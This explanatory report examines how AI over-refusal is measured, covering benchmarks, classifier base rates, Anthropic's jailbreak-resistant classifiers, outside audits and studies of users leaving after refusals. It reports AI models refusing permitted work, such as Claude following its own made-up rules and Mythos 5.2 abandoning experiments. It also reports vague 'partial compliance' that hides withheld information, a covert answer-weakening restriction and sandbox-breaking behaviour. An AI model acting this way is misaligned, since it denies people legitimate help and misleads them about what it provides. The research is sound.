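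Jordan's collection also includes a pair of prompt sets from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which give an up-to-date J. Counting blocks and written refusals together, Opus 5 stopped 89.7% of 97 harmful prompts and 8.0% of 100 benign ones, so its J is 0.82. If only written refusals counted, it would be 0.67. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5, which had no classifier blocks, refused 95.9% of the harmful prompts and 9.0% of the benign ones, for a J of 0.87. Each set has only about 100 prompts, so the gap of 0.05 is well within sampling error and can't show which system better distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones.

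### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis launched a composite score that will probably reach many more reader than the research papers. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the score as combining four public evaluations, one based on OR-Bench, with a new test of whether models still refuse when common tricks are used. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

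That weight can change the ranking. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 92%. The second has the higher J, 0.82 against 0.78. But in an average that counts refusals of harmful requests twice (a weighting invented for this example), the first scores higher, 92.0 against 90.7. The company justifies its weighting by the nature of the harms covered, which is reasonable for those harms. Scale Labs, whose FORTRESS test supplies another part of the index, reports the two scores separately on its own leaderboard, though it too ranks models by risk and puts over-refusal in parentheses.

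The index covers only "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use", which Artificial Analysis chose with industry partners. The categories include offensive hacking, child safety, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons. The company deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It calls this selection a starting point and plans to add more nuanced harms.

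This choice avoids many arguments about labels, but it also excludes dual-use requests, because they have a legitimate use by definition. Those requests are what make an interim blanket refusal hard to lift. A model could refuse every request for a weapon, answer every harmless counterpart, and still refuse most working virologists. Its high score would be accurate but would not be evidence for or against lifting the block.

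Comparisons between open and closed models also need care. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers to imitate what a motivated attacker could do. An open model that a company runs behind its own classifier may refuse far more often than the same model does in the index's tests.

### From a score to real traffic

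Suppose a model refuses 20% of a benchmark's benign prompts, and requests like those prompts make up 0.5% of its legitimate traffic. Out of a million legitimate requests, 5,000 are of that kind, and the model refuses 1,000 of them. If it answers everything else, its refusal rate on legitimate traffic is 0.1%, which is 1/200 of its refusal rate on the benchmark.

But the benchmark doesn't cover the other 995,000 requests. If the model refuses one in a thousand of those, that adds 995 refusals and almost doubles the total, to 1,995. A second model that refused only 10% of the benchmark prompts but two in a thousand of the ordinary requests would get a better score, yet it would refuse more legitimate requests overall (500 + 1,990 = 2,490).

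Even the estimate of 1,000 may be too high. Benchmark builders discard alarming-looking prompts that no model refuses, but users send those too, so the real refusal rate for alarming-looking requests is probably below 20%.

With an interim blanket refusal, the bias can run in the opposite direction. A blanket rule on biology blocks plain questions about cell division, which models normally answer. A test builder who keeps only prompts that some model refuses would discard those questions, and so leave out perhaps the largest group of people the rule affects. A developer therefore needs a sample of ordinary requests on the blocked subject as well as difficult ones. Subject-specific material, such as RefusalBench for biology, Health-ORSC-Bench for health and data from a cyber defence competition, comes closer to this than general benchmarks do.

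### Disputed labels

Every figure so far depends on the "benign" prompts being benign. Cui and colleagues checked their three voting models against three paid workers and an expert on 100 prompts. The voting models agreed with the majority label 93% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for the workers, though this comparison slightly favours the models because their own vote counted towards the majority. Of the 76 prompts the models labelled safe, the majority labelled four harmful, or about 5%.

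A 5% labeling error matters little in a set of 80,000 prompts, but selecting the prompts that models refuse raises the share that are mislabeled. Suppose 50 of 1,000 "safe" prompts are actually harmful, and models refuse 90% of those but only 5% of the benign ones. They will refuse 45 harmful prompts and about 48 benign ones. A "hard" subset made from these refusals would be almost half harmful, and a model would be right to refuse the harmful prompts. These refusal rates are invented, but the effect arises whenever builders select for refusal. Before citing a score on such a subset, a developer should have specialists relabel the refused prompts.

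Some disagreements over what counts as over-refusal are about principle. For copyright, Cheng and colleagues assume that educational use is fair use, but they accept that some companies would rather not generate copyrighted material at all. At least two of three judge models found harmful content in FLUX1.1 Pro's output for 24.5% of the study's benign copyright prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts any refusal of a benign task, such as translation, as over-refusal, no matter how harmful the text is. A developer worried about someone translating instructions for a weapon would reject that definition.

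The annotators for FalseReject kept prompts that a model could answer safely given enough context, but the model receives the prompts without that context. Asking what the user means, or answering only the harmless interpretation, may therefore be sensible.

### Conversations, leaked prompts and tuning

Most of these benchmarks send a single message, whereas real users explain themselves over several. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 scenarios, such as an ethics course or a magical world, with 20 prompts each. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the paper's single safe prompts, but in the scenarios it fully complied only a little over 60% of the time on average. Some of the later refusals may have been reasonable rather than failures to use context, because many of the prompts would be unsafe outside the scenario and the models were given its description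 only at the first turn. After that, they were given only the new prompt and their own last four answers.

Published prompts can also leak into developers' training data, which is known as contamination. A model may then handle the published prompts well but still refuse new ones like them. XSTest's saturation could reflect real progress, leaked prompts or both. A tester could find out by writing new prompts of the same ten types and comparing the scores. Scale Labs keeps some of its prompts private to guard against contamination.

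Developers can also deliberately train models to do well on these tests. Zhang and colleagues released 15,000 training examples made by the same process as their test prompts, and report that training on them greatly reduces unnecessary refusals without making models less safe overall. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes training in which half the reward on harmless prompts depends on GPT-5 mini finding no refusal in the answer. Both are sensible ways to reduce over-refusal, but a model trained this way will score better on a benchmark with similar prompts and a similar judge even if it has learned little about other kinds of requests.

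Pu and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to relax safeguards, because OverBench does not examine justified refusals. A developer deciding whether to lift a restriction would do better to commission a private set of harmful and benign prompts from people who work in the blocked subject, and to leave it unused until the review date.

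## Counting refusals in deployed systems

A private test set shows how a system treats chosen requests, but not how often real people send them. The company that runs the system can measure that frequency from its logs.

### From a log entry to an estimate

A provider can log each classifier decision, each refusal by the model itself, each fallback to another model, and any retry or appeal that follows. Developers who connect their own software to the model may also receive error codes, which they can count themselves.

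Those codes can be misleading. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused some correctly formatted requests with "invalid request" errors, which a developer could mistake for a bug. Classifiers can also flag requests that the system doesn't go on to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a first check that takes little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful classifier, and only 0.05% of all traffic is refused. Counting every flag from the first check as a refusal would give a total about 110 times too high.

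Even an accurate count of blocks doesn't show how many were wrong. To estimate that, the provider has to have specialists label a random sample of blocked requests as legitimate or harmful under a written rule. Suppose a system blocks 5,000 requests in a month, and specialists read 400 of them and judge 380, or 95%, to be legitimate. That suggests 4,750 wrong blocks. Sampling error puts the true share between about 93% and 97%, so the provider should report a range of roughly 4,650 to 4,850.

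The 95% is the share of blocks that were wrong. People easily confuse it with the share of legitimate requests that the system blocked, which is a little under 0.5% because nearly all of the million requests were legitimate.

A sample can be large enough overall but too small for the group that matters. If only 10 of the 400 requests came from virologists and 8 of those were legitimate, the true share for virologists could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The provider can fix this by sampling more heavily from small groups, then weighting the results by each group's actual share of the blocks.

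Disagreement between specialists can change the estimate more than sampling error does. If two specialists disagree about 40 of the 400 requests, counting those 40 as legitimate instead of harmful moves the estimate by 10 percentage points. The provider should therefore have at least two people label each request independently, and publish the estimate with the disputed requests counted each way.

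Appeals can't replace a random sample of blocked requests, because they come only from people who noticed the block, thought it was wrong and had time to complain. The provider also needs to sample requests that the classifier let through, to find harmful requests that the model answered and legitimate ones that it refused or answered badly.

### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions in a month and send 10 requests per session. The system blocks one request from each of 100 people, then blocks it again when they reword it in the same session.

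| Counted by | Blocked | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Session | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| User | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

All three rates are correct, although the last is 50 times the first. If the system instead blocked every request from two people and none from anyone else, all three rates would be 0.2%. The rate per request is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that rate can't tell whether a tenth of the users had a nuisance or two of them lost the service completely.

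The choice of subject makes at least as much difference. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tests several safety classifiers trained from written rules. One that guarded against chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of conversations from the Claude website. On chemistry questions from real chatbot users, it blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% the model already refused. It also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test at about PhD level.

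The rate on the hardest questions was almost 70 times the increase on ordinary traffic. A professional chemist could find the system nearly unusable even if the provider truthfully reported that it hardly affected anyone.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

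- 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99 of them.
- 999,900 are legitimate, and the classifier blocks about 5,000 of them.

It therefore blocks about 5,099 requests, and 98% of those are legitimate. In general, if *p* is the base rate of harmful requests, *c* is the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then:

Share of blocks that are legitimate = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

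The classifier is accurate by most standards, but legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a small error rate on them produces most of the blocks. For even half of the blocks to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.01%, a fiftieth of its value here. If only nine in a million requests were harmful, the rate at which Anthropic's search flagged its contractors' conversations, the share of blocked requests that are legitimate would rise to 99.8%.

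This classifier wrongly blocks only 0.5% of legitimate requests, but 98% of its blocks are wrong, so its developer and its critics can each cite a figure in their favor. It refuses about 50 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. Whether that is justified depends, like the choice of weights in Youden's J, on how bad the harm would be and how much each refused user loses, which neither percentage measures.

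The average of 50 can also make a strict setting look better than it is. Suppose a looser setting would catch 95 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly block only 1,000 legitimate ones. The stricter setting stops 4 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 4,000 more legitimate ones, or 1,000 for each additional harmful request it stops. A developer choosing between the two settings should use that figure.

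### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers show how far a refusal rate can move. The company paid testers to attack a prototype built to withstand jailbreaks. The prototype held up well but refused about 44% of traffic from the Claude website, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then wrote more rules describing harmless content, generated more training data and adjusted the classifiers' blocking thresholds. A later version for chemical weapons stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and added 23.7% to computing costs.

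| Classifiers | Weapons covered | Refusals | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 44% | Claude website traffic |
| Improved version (2025) | Same four | About 1.74% | Claude website traffic |
| Improved version (2025) | Chemical only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 5,000 random conversations |
| Successor (2026) | Same four | 0.05% | All queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one month |

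The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so sampling error alone would allow anything from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The successor's first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The model computes these anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic and recorded what they would have blocked. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions.

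The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports from its original system compares 0.38% of conversations with 0.05% of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The earlier classifiers also covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the fall to 0.05% was about a third. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they were easier to attack and took more compute to run.

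Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on "harmless queries", whereas the paper counts all queries. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 queries out of a million. All 500 refusals would be wrong only if none of those queries were harmful. If 100 were harmful, 400 refusals would be wrong. Without a labelled sample, the figure therefore gives only an upper limit on wrong refusals. That limit is low, although these classifiers target a narrow range of dangerous content. A rule that blocks a whole subject, such as the original biology block on Fable 5, stops far more queries.

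### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers also report refusals of benign requests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These figures usually come from test prompts, so they belong with the benchmarks in the previous section, not with rates on real traffic. According to *Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of benign single-message requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6. But Mythos Preview did worse on harmful prompts about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, failing more than a quarter of them, while Opus 4.6 failed fewer than 5%.

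Rates this close to zero suggest that the prompts are easy. By contrast, when Jordan tested Opus 5 on FalseReject, almost 29% of the prompts ended in a block or a written refusal. Anthropic has also separately tested benign requests of "higher difficulty". Results in a specialised field can differ from the overall results. For example, in cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often.

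A reader of a system card also has to check which part of the system a statement covers. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". It also explains that Anthropic has temporarily widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers while it works to reduce their false positives. Both statements can be true, because a classifier can block a request that the model would answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, so those results don't include the extra blocks that Fable users encounter.

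The Fable 5.1 card also defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, if the policy is to block most virology, blocking a vaccine researcher's question counts as a correct decision. A developer with a broad policy could have zero false positives and still refuse thousands of legitimate requests. Specialists who label a sample of blocked requests should judge whether each request was legitimate, and record separately whether the policy covered it.

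### Audits from outside

Outsiders can't read a provider's logs, but they can track changes in refusals by sending the same requests repeatedly. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to do this every two weeks. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, on the assumption that a model should refuse very little of an encyclopedia. Between July and September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

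The gap between the two OpenAI models fits the company's account that GPT-5 refuses less, but it may have little to do with safety. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, both models would have refused a little over 1% of the time. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages. Their count leaves out answers that neither repeated the text nor openly refused. GPT-5 often offered a summary or removed passages, so its low rate may partly reflect a change in how it refuses.

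Repeated testing can reveal changes that a company has not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. This coincided with a Texas bill on abortion medication, but the audit can't show whether OpenAI changed a policy or why.

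That 20% was only two pages, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Dai and colleagues therefore sent several prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed in the regular rounds. One request per page was not enough to detect this, but sending every request 100 times would raise the fees for a year of weekly audits from between $11,180 and $14,300 to more than a million dollars.

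AI Watchman sends its requests through an API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model, whereas most people use a chat website or app. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by putting 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the web chat. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers and labelled 18% of web chat answers as moderated for both Gemini and GPT-5, compared with 9% of API answers for Gemini and 13% for GPT-5.

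For ChatGPT, that is a difference of five answers, which could easily be chance. A separate classifier that rated each answer individually also found more moderation on the web, at 82% against 58%, so the direction is probably right. The size of the gap is much less certain, because GPT-4o's judgments of which answer was more moderated matched the human annotators' only about half the time. Some of the statements were also clearly harmful, including one about how to kill a country's leader, so stricter moderation was not always over-refusal. The DALL-E 3 results in the previous section are stronger evidence of over-refusal, because the website refused far more benign prompts than the API did. A developer that tests only its API may therefore underestimate how much a block harms people who use its website.

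### What the logs leave out

A refusal rate can fall either because the classifier has improved or because users have given up asking. A provider can check for this by tracking how many requests it receives on the subject, as well as how many it blocks. Users who have learned which words to avoid are harder to notice. A nurse might leave the word "overdose" out of a question and get a vaguer answer, but the conversation would look normal.

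A count of blocks also leaves out answers that the system has quietly weakened. Fable 5's hidden restriction on developing other advanced language models worked this way for the first two days after launch. According to iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), the system did not warn users or switch them to another model, and the possible methods included altering their prompts and steering the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could estimate this because it had built the restriction, but affected users had no refusal to notice or appeal.

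The weakening is sometimes unplanned. In the same article, Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus said that during long tasks, Claude sometimes follows its own made-up rules so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. In tests on open research problems, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. Some of those stops may be due to unreliability rather than excessive caution. Either way, a log of classifier blocks would not include them. Anthropic asked users with unfinished tasks to send in their session identifiers so that it could investigate.

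Privacy limits what a provider can learn even from the blocks it does record. Users may not want strangers to read their conversations, and a provider may have promised some business customers not to keep theirs. If those customers include hospitals and drug companies, a random sample of the remaining blocks will underrepresent the professionals who lose most from a refusal. The provider can have a model label the conversations so fewer people read them, but the poor agreement between GPT-4o and the human annotators suggests that specialists would still need to check some labels. It could also ask blocked users for permission to review their requests, although those who agree may differ from those who don't.

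Finally, the provider decides what to publish. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A 55% drop could be from 2% of requests to 0.9% or from 0.02% to 0.009%, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are wrong. An outsider would need the number of blocks, the number of requests and users they came from, and the results of a labelled sample, preferably drawn by somebody outside the company.

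## What users do after a refusal

Even a complete count of wrong blocks would not show how much each one harmed the person who asked. One clue in a provider's logs is whether the user continued the conversation or left.

Companies watch abandonment closely because it loses them customers. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites research on a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of long-term departures. This doesn't mean that 45% of failed exchanges drove a customer away. Abandonment is a particular concern for businesses that build companion apps, role-play games or customer-service bots on another company's model, because their users often send risky messages and the businesses can't adjust how often the model refuses.

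Comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer can be misleading because the two groups asked for different things. Someone who types an obscene dare to see what happens may leave after one reply whatever it says, and models refuse messages like that more often. In the logs of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, users who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message. After Kireyev adjusted for the content of the requests, the gap was 3 points. The unadjusted comparison can also understate how many users leave because of a refusal. In one set of logs for GPT-4o mini, refused users were 2 points more likely to continue, but after adjustment they were about 5 points less likely, with a wide margin of error.

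A randomised trial, in which the provider chooses at random which requests to refuse, would remove the problem. For risky requests, though, the provider would have to answer some that it should refuse under its own policy.

### Comparing chance refusals with chance answers

Kireyev's method uses randomness already in the logs. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. For example, two conversations with the open model Vicuna-13b began with an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The user whose request was refused left, while the user who got an answer continued the conversation.

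The conversations come from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which researchers gathered from free websites where people could chat with various models. For each conversation, Kireyev recorded whether a judge model classified the first reply as a refusal and whether the user then sent another message. The analysis covers only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text for content such as violence or hate. This cutoff is so low that the sample includes an exam question about the facial nerve as well as the request "Write a python code to destroy world".

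Exact duplicates are too rare to give a precise answer alone. For the main estimate, Kireyev therefore trained statistical models to predict two things from a prompt's content and moderation score: the chance *e* that the model refuses it, and the chance *m* that the user continues after an answer. If *Y* is 1 when the user continues and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of refused conversations, then:

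Effect = (1/*n*) × [sum over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered conversations of (*Y* − *m*) × *e*/(1 − *e*)]

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. In one conversation, GPT-4 Turbo refused to write a cartoon episode about hypnosis. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 0.293, but the user left, so the conversation contributes −0.293. The second sum corrects *m* where it was wrong about users who did get an answer, and gives most weight to prompts that the model was likely to refuse. (The main text of the paper prints the formula for an average over all conversations, but its worked example uses this one and reproduces the published figure.)

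The study covers 15 models. Some appear in more than one sample, so there are 19 estimates. Of these, 13 met Kireyev's standards for precision. The "enriched" WildChat samples contain only conversations above the moderation cutoff, while the "general" ones come from ordinary traffic before Kireyev applied the cutoff.

| Model | Sample | Dates | Effect of a refusal on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
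|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, enriched | Apr–Jun 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, enriched | Nov 2023–Mar 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | Apr–Aug 2023 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, enriched | Jan–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | Aug–Oct 2024 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
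| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | Apr–Aug 2023 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, enriched | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | Apr–Aug 2023 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, enriched | Aug–Nov 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, enriched | Apr–Jul 2025 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
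| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | Apr–Aug 2023 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, enriched | Jun 2023–Feb 2024 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal made users 3 to 17 points less likely to continue. In the other six, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The largest effect was among users whom GPT-4 refused. Kireyev's figures imply that about 34% of them would have sent another message after an answer, but only about 17% did so after the refusal. The refusal therefore halved the number who stayed, though about two-thirds would have left anyway, some presumably because one answer was all they needed.

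Staying in the conversation after a refusal is also ambiguous, because many users who stay are still trying to get the first answer. Across the 13 samples, 58% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or reworded the refused request, another 20% were jailbreak attempts or other pressure, and only 10% moved on to a new topic. Kireyev therefore treats the negative estimates as a minimum.

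This also explains the positive figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In that sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the effect shrank from about 7 points (under a version of the method that pairs similar prompts) to 1.9, which could easily be chance. A product manager who saw only the original figure might conclude that refusals keep people engaged.

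### How far the estimates carry

The method assumes that once two prompts match in content and moderation score, only chance determines which one the model refuses. This could fail if something the matching misses, such as writing style or a jailbreak marker, affects both refusals and whether people stay. To overturn six of the 13 estimates, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal, but a weaker one could overturn the other seven.

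The estimates also depend on which model labels the replies. Kireyev's two judge models agreed on 89% of first replies. With the second judge's labels alone, the three GPT-4 estimates stayed clearly negative, at 7 to 14 points, but the Vicuna-13b estimate shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and could have been due to chance.

The loss in the table appears to shrink with each GPT-4 release, from 17 points to 13 to 10, but the intervals overlap so much that there may have been no decline. The intervals for GPT-4o's two results, 7.6 and 2.9, also overlap too much to show a real difference. Kireyev reads these two results as a sign that the loss depends partly on who the users are. That is plausible, though the results don't prove it, and it is a good reason for a company to measure the loss among its own users. Labelling the conversations costs about $0.30 per 1,000.

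The logs are also old. They run from April 2023 to July 2025, and every model in them has since been superseded. The most recent one, GPT-4.1 mini, shows almost no effect, though 96% of its conversations came from repeat visitors, who may be unusually persistent. The logs don't show what users do when they get a fallback instead of a bare refusal. Kireyev adds that both websites attracted enthusiasts and testers, so the figures shouldn't be applied to consumer products.

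The method has a more basic limitation when applied to an interim blanket refusal, because it needs a system that sometimes answers what it usually refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, and so few comparable prompts got an answer that Kireyev could not estimate the effect precisely. A blanket rule on biology would leave even fewer answered prompts to compare. Safety classifiers add to the problem, because a classifier with a fixed threshold normally gives the same result for the same text every time. Ordinary biology questions might also be left out of the analysis, since a tool that detects violence or hate would probably score them near zero.

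The developer of such a block controls the classifier, so it could run a better test, a randomized trial. It could choose requests it already considers safe, such as elementary questions about cells, lift the block for a random tenth of the people who ask them, and compare what the two groups do next. Kireyev accepts that such a trial is preferable where a company can run one.

### Choosing between an answer and a refusal

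Researchers have also asked people which replies they prefer, whereas abandonment shows only whether people left. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where a person sends a prompt, sees replies from two models and either picks the better reply or declares a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, then trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical or safety grounds from technical ones, such as having no access to current prices. The classifier was right on 88% of held-out replies.

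| Type of reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

The difference remained after Pasch controlled for the competing models and the length of their replies, with an ethical refusal lowering the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. People may resent being judged more than they resent a tool's limits, although the votes don't record anyone's reasons. Longer refusals did better, as did those that engaged with the request.

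About 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal passed OpenAI's moderation tool without a flag. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. The 70% figure is not an over-refusal rate, though, because an unflagged prompt isn't necessarily legitimate. Pasch warns that the tool can miss subtler problems, and it might not flag a carefully worded question about growing a dangerous virus.

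The votes are also a weak measure of how much an answer was worth. Voters prefer almost any answer to none when they see the two side by side, and they aren't the ones harmed if the answer helps someone hurt a third person. Even when the tool had flagged a prompt as a request for help with something illicit, refusals won only 15% of the time.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether a user's purpose makes a difference. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight requests with a motive attached, for a total of 3,840 rated replies. In one case, a participant asked for classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or as someone who wanted to turn the jokes against particular groups. The reply was one of five types:

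- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered something related
- "partial compliance", which gives general information but nothing specific enough to act on
- a full answer

Participants liked the full answer best whatever their motive, which had a negligible effect on their ratings. Their ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what they expected. Partial compliance was the next best response, and it cut the damage to users' perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participants were playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether they stayed in it, so the result may not hold for people with real bad intentions. But it suggests that satisfaction scores don't show whether a refusal was right or wrong.

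Partial compliance can leave users unaware that they are missing information, a drawback that these ratings would not reveal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague response in which the model doesn't disclose that it is holding anything back, "creating an illusion of compliance". Users who don't know that something is missing have no reason to look for it elsewhere, so a developer could raise satisfaction while leaving more people without the help they needed. OpenAI trains GPT-5 to give safe completions, which avoid this problem when the model openly declines to give the dangerous detail.

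People can also be more satisfied with a reply that is worse for them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each on subjects such as health and law, with replies that were correct, false or refusals. Participants could tell to some extent which replies were false and rated them less accurate, but still preferred them to refusals. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, but users could likewise be more satisfied with a dangerous answer than with a refusal that was better for them.

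Nahar and colleagues also found that when 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, a polite explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, but when 4 were refusals, it brought no clear improvement. A biologist working under a blanket rule would be refused far more often than that.

### When leaving is a loss to society

Suppose a refusal drives 100 people away from a public chatbot, and each finds the answer on a rival's website in two minutes. The provider loses 100 customers, who together lose only 200 minutes. Now suppose that 20 chemists work for a company that allows only one AI system, and each loses an hour because of the same refusal. They can't switch to another system, so measured abandonment is zero, but together they lose 1,200 minutes, six times as much as the first group.

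In the first case, most of the provider's loss isn't a loss to society either. If the rival gains the subscription fee that the provider loses, the money has only changed hands. A company that adds its lost revenue to the cost of a block, *C*, would overstate that cost.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied how users move between rival models. They fitted a choice model to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to infer how much people value quality and dislike refusals from the replies they pick. The choice model also covers whether users send a risky prompt at all. Commercial models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more, so weaker open-source models could compete for users with risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino find that if every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could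 become more concentrated in favour of the commercial models.

These market shares come from a model of votes on a website, not from records of customers switching. If the result is roughly right, many refused users have alternatives, which would raise *s*, the share who get equal help elsewhere. But *s* would rise less than the shift in market share implies, because those alternatives are weaker.

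Attackers can switch to another model too, which reduces both the harm the block prevents and the harm it does to legitimate users, but not necessarily by the same amount. A student who wants cell division explained will do fine with a weaker model, while someone designing a drug or a weapon may need the strongest one available. Figures on switching therefore need to be broken down by type of request, like the rest of the estimate.

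When a request was harmful, the developer may have wanted the user to leave. An average over all refused users counts a jailbreaker who gives up as a loss, just like a toxicology student who gives up. None of these studies has specialists judge which refused requests were legitimate, so none of them measures the harm from over-refusal specifically. A provider could measure it by taking the sample of blocked requests that specialists have already labelled and tracking abandonment only among users whose requests were legitimate.

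To learn what users did after a refusal, a provider could ask a random sample of them, a few days later, whether they found what they needed, where, and how long it took. It should ask the same questions of people who got an answer, because some of them won't have found what they needed either. Users who left for good are the least likely to reply, and leaving without looking elsewhere may be the worst outcome for some of them, such as a person who was refused during a conversation about mental health. The survey would give only a rough range for *s*.

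### Commercial motives

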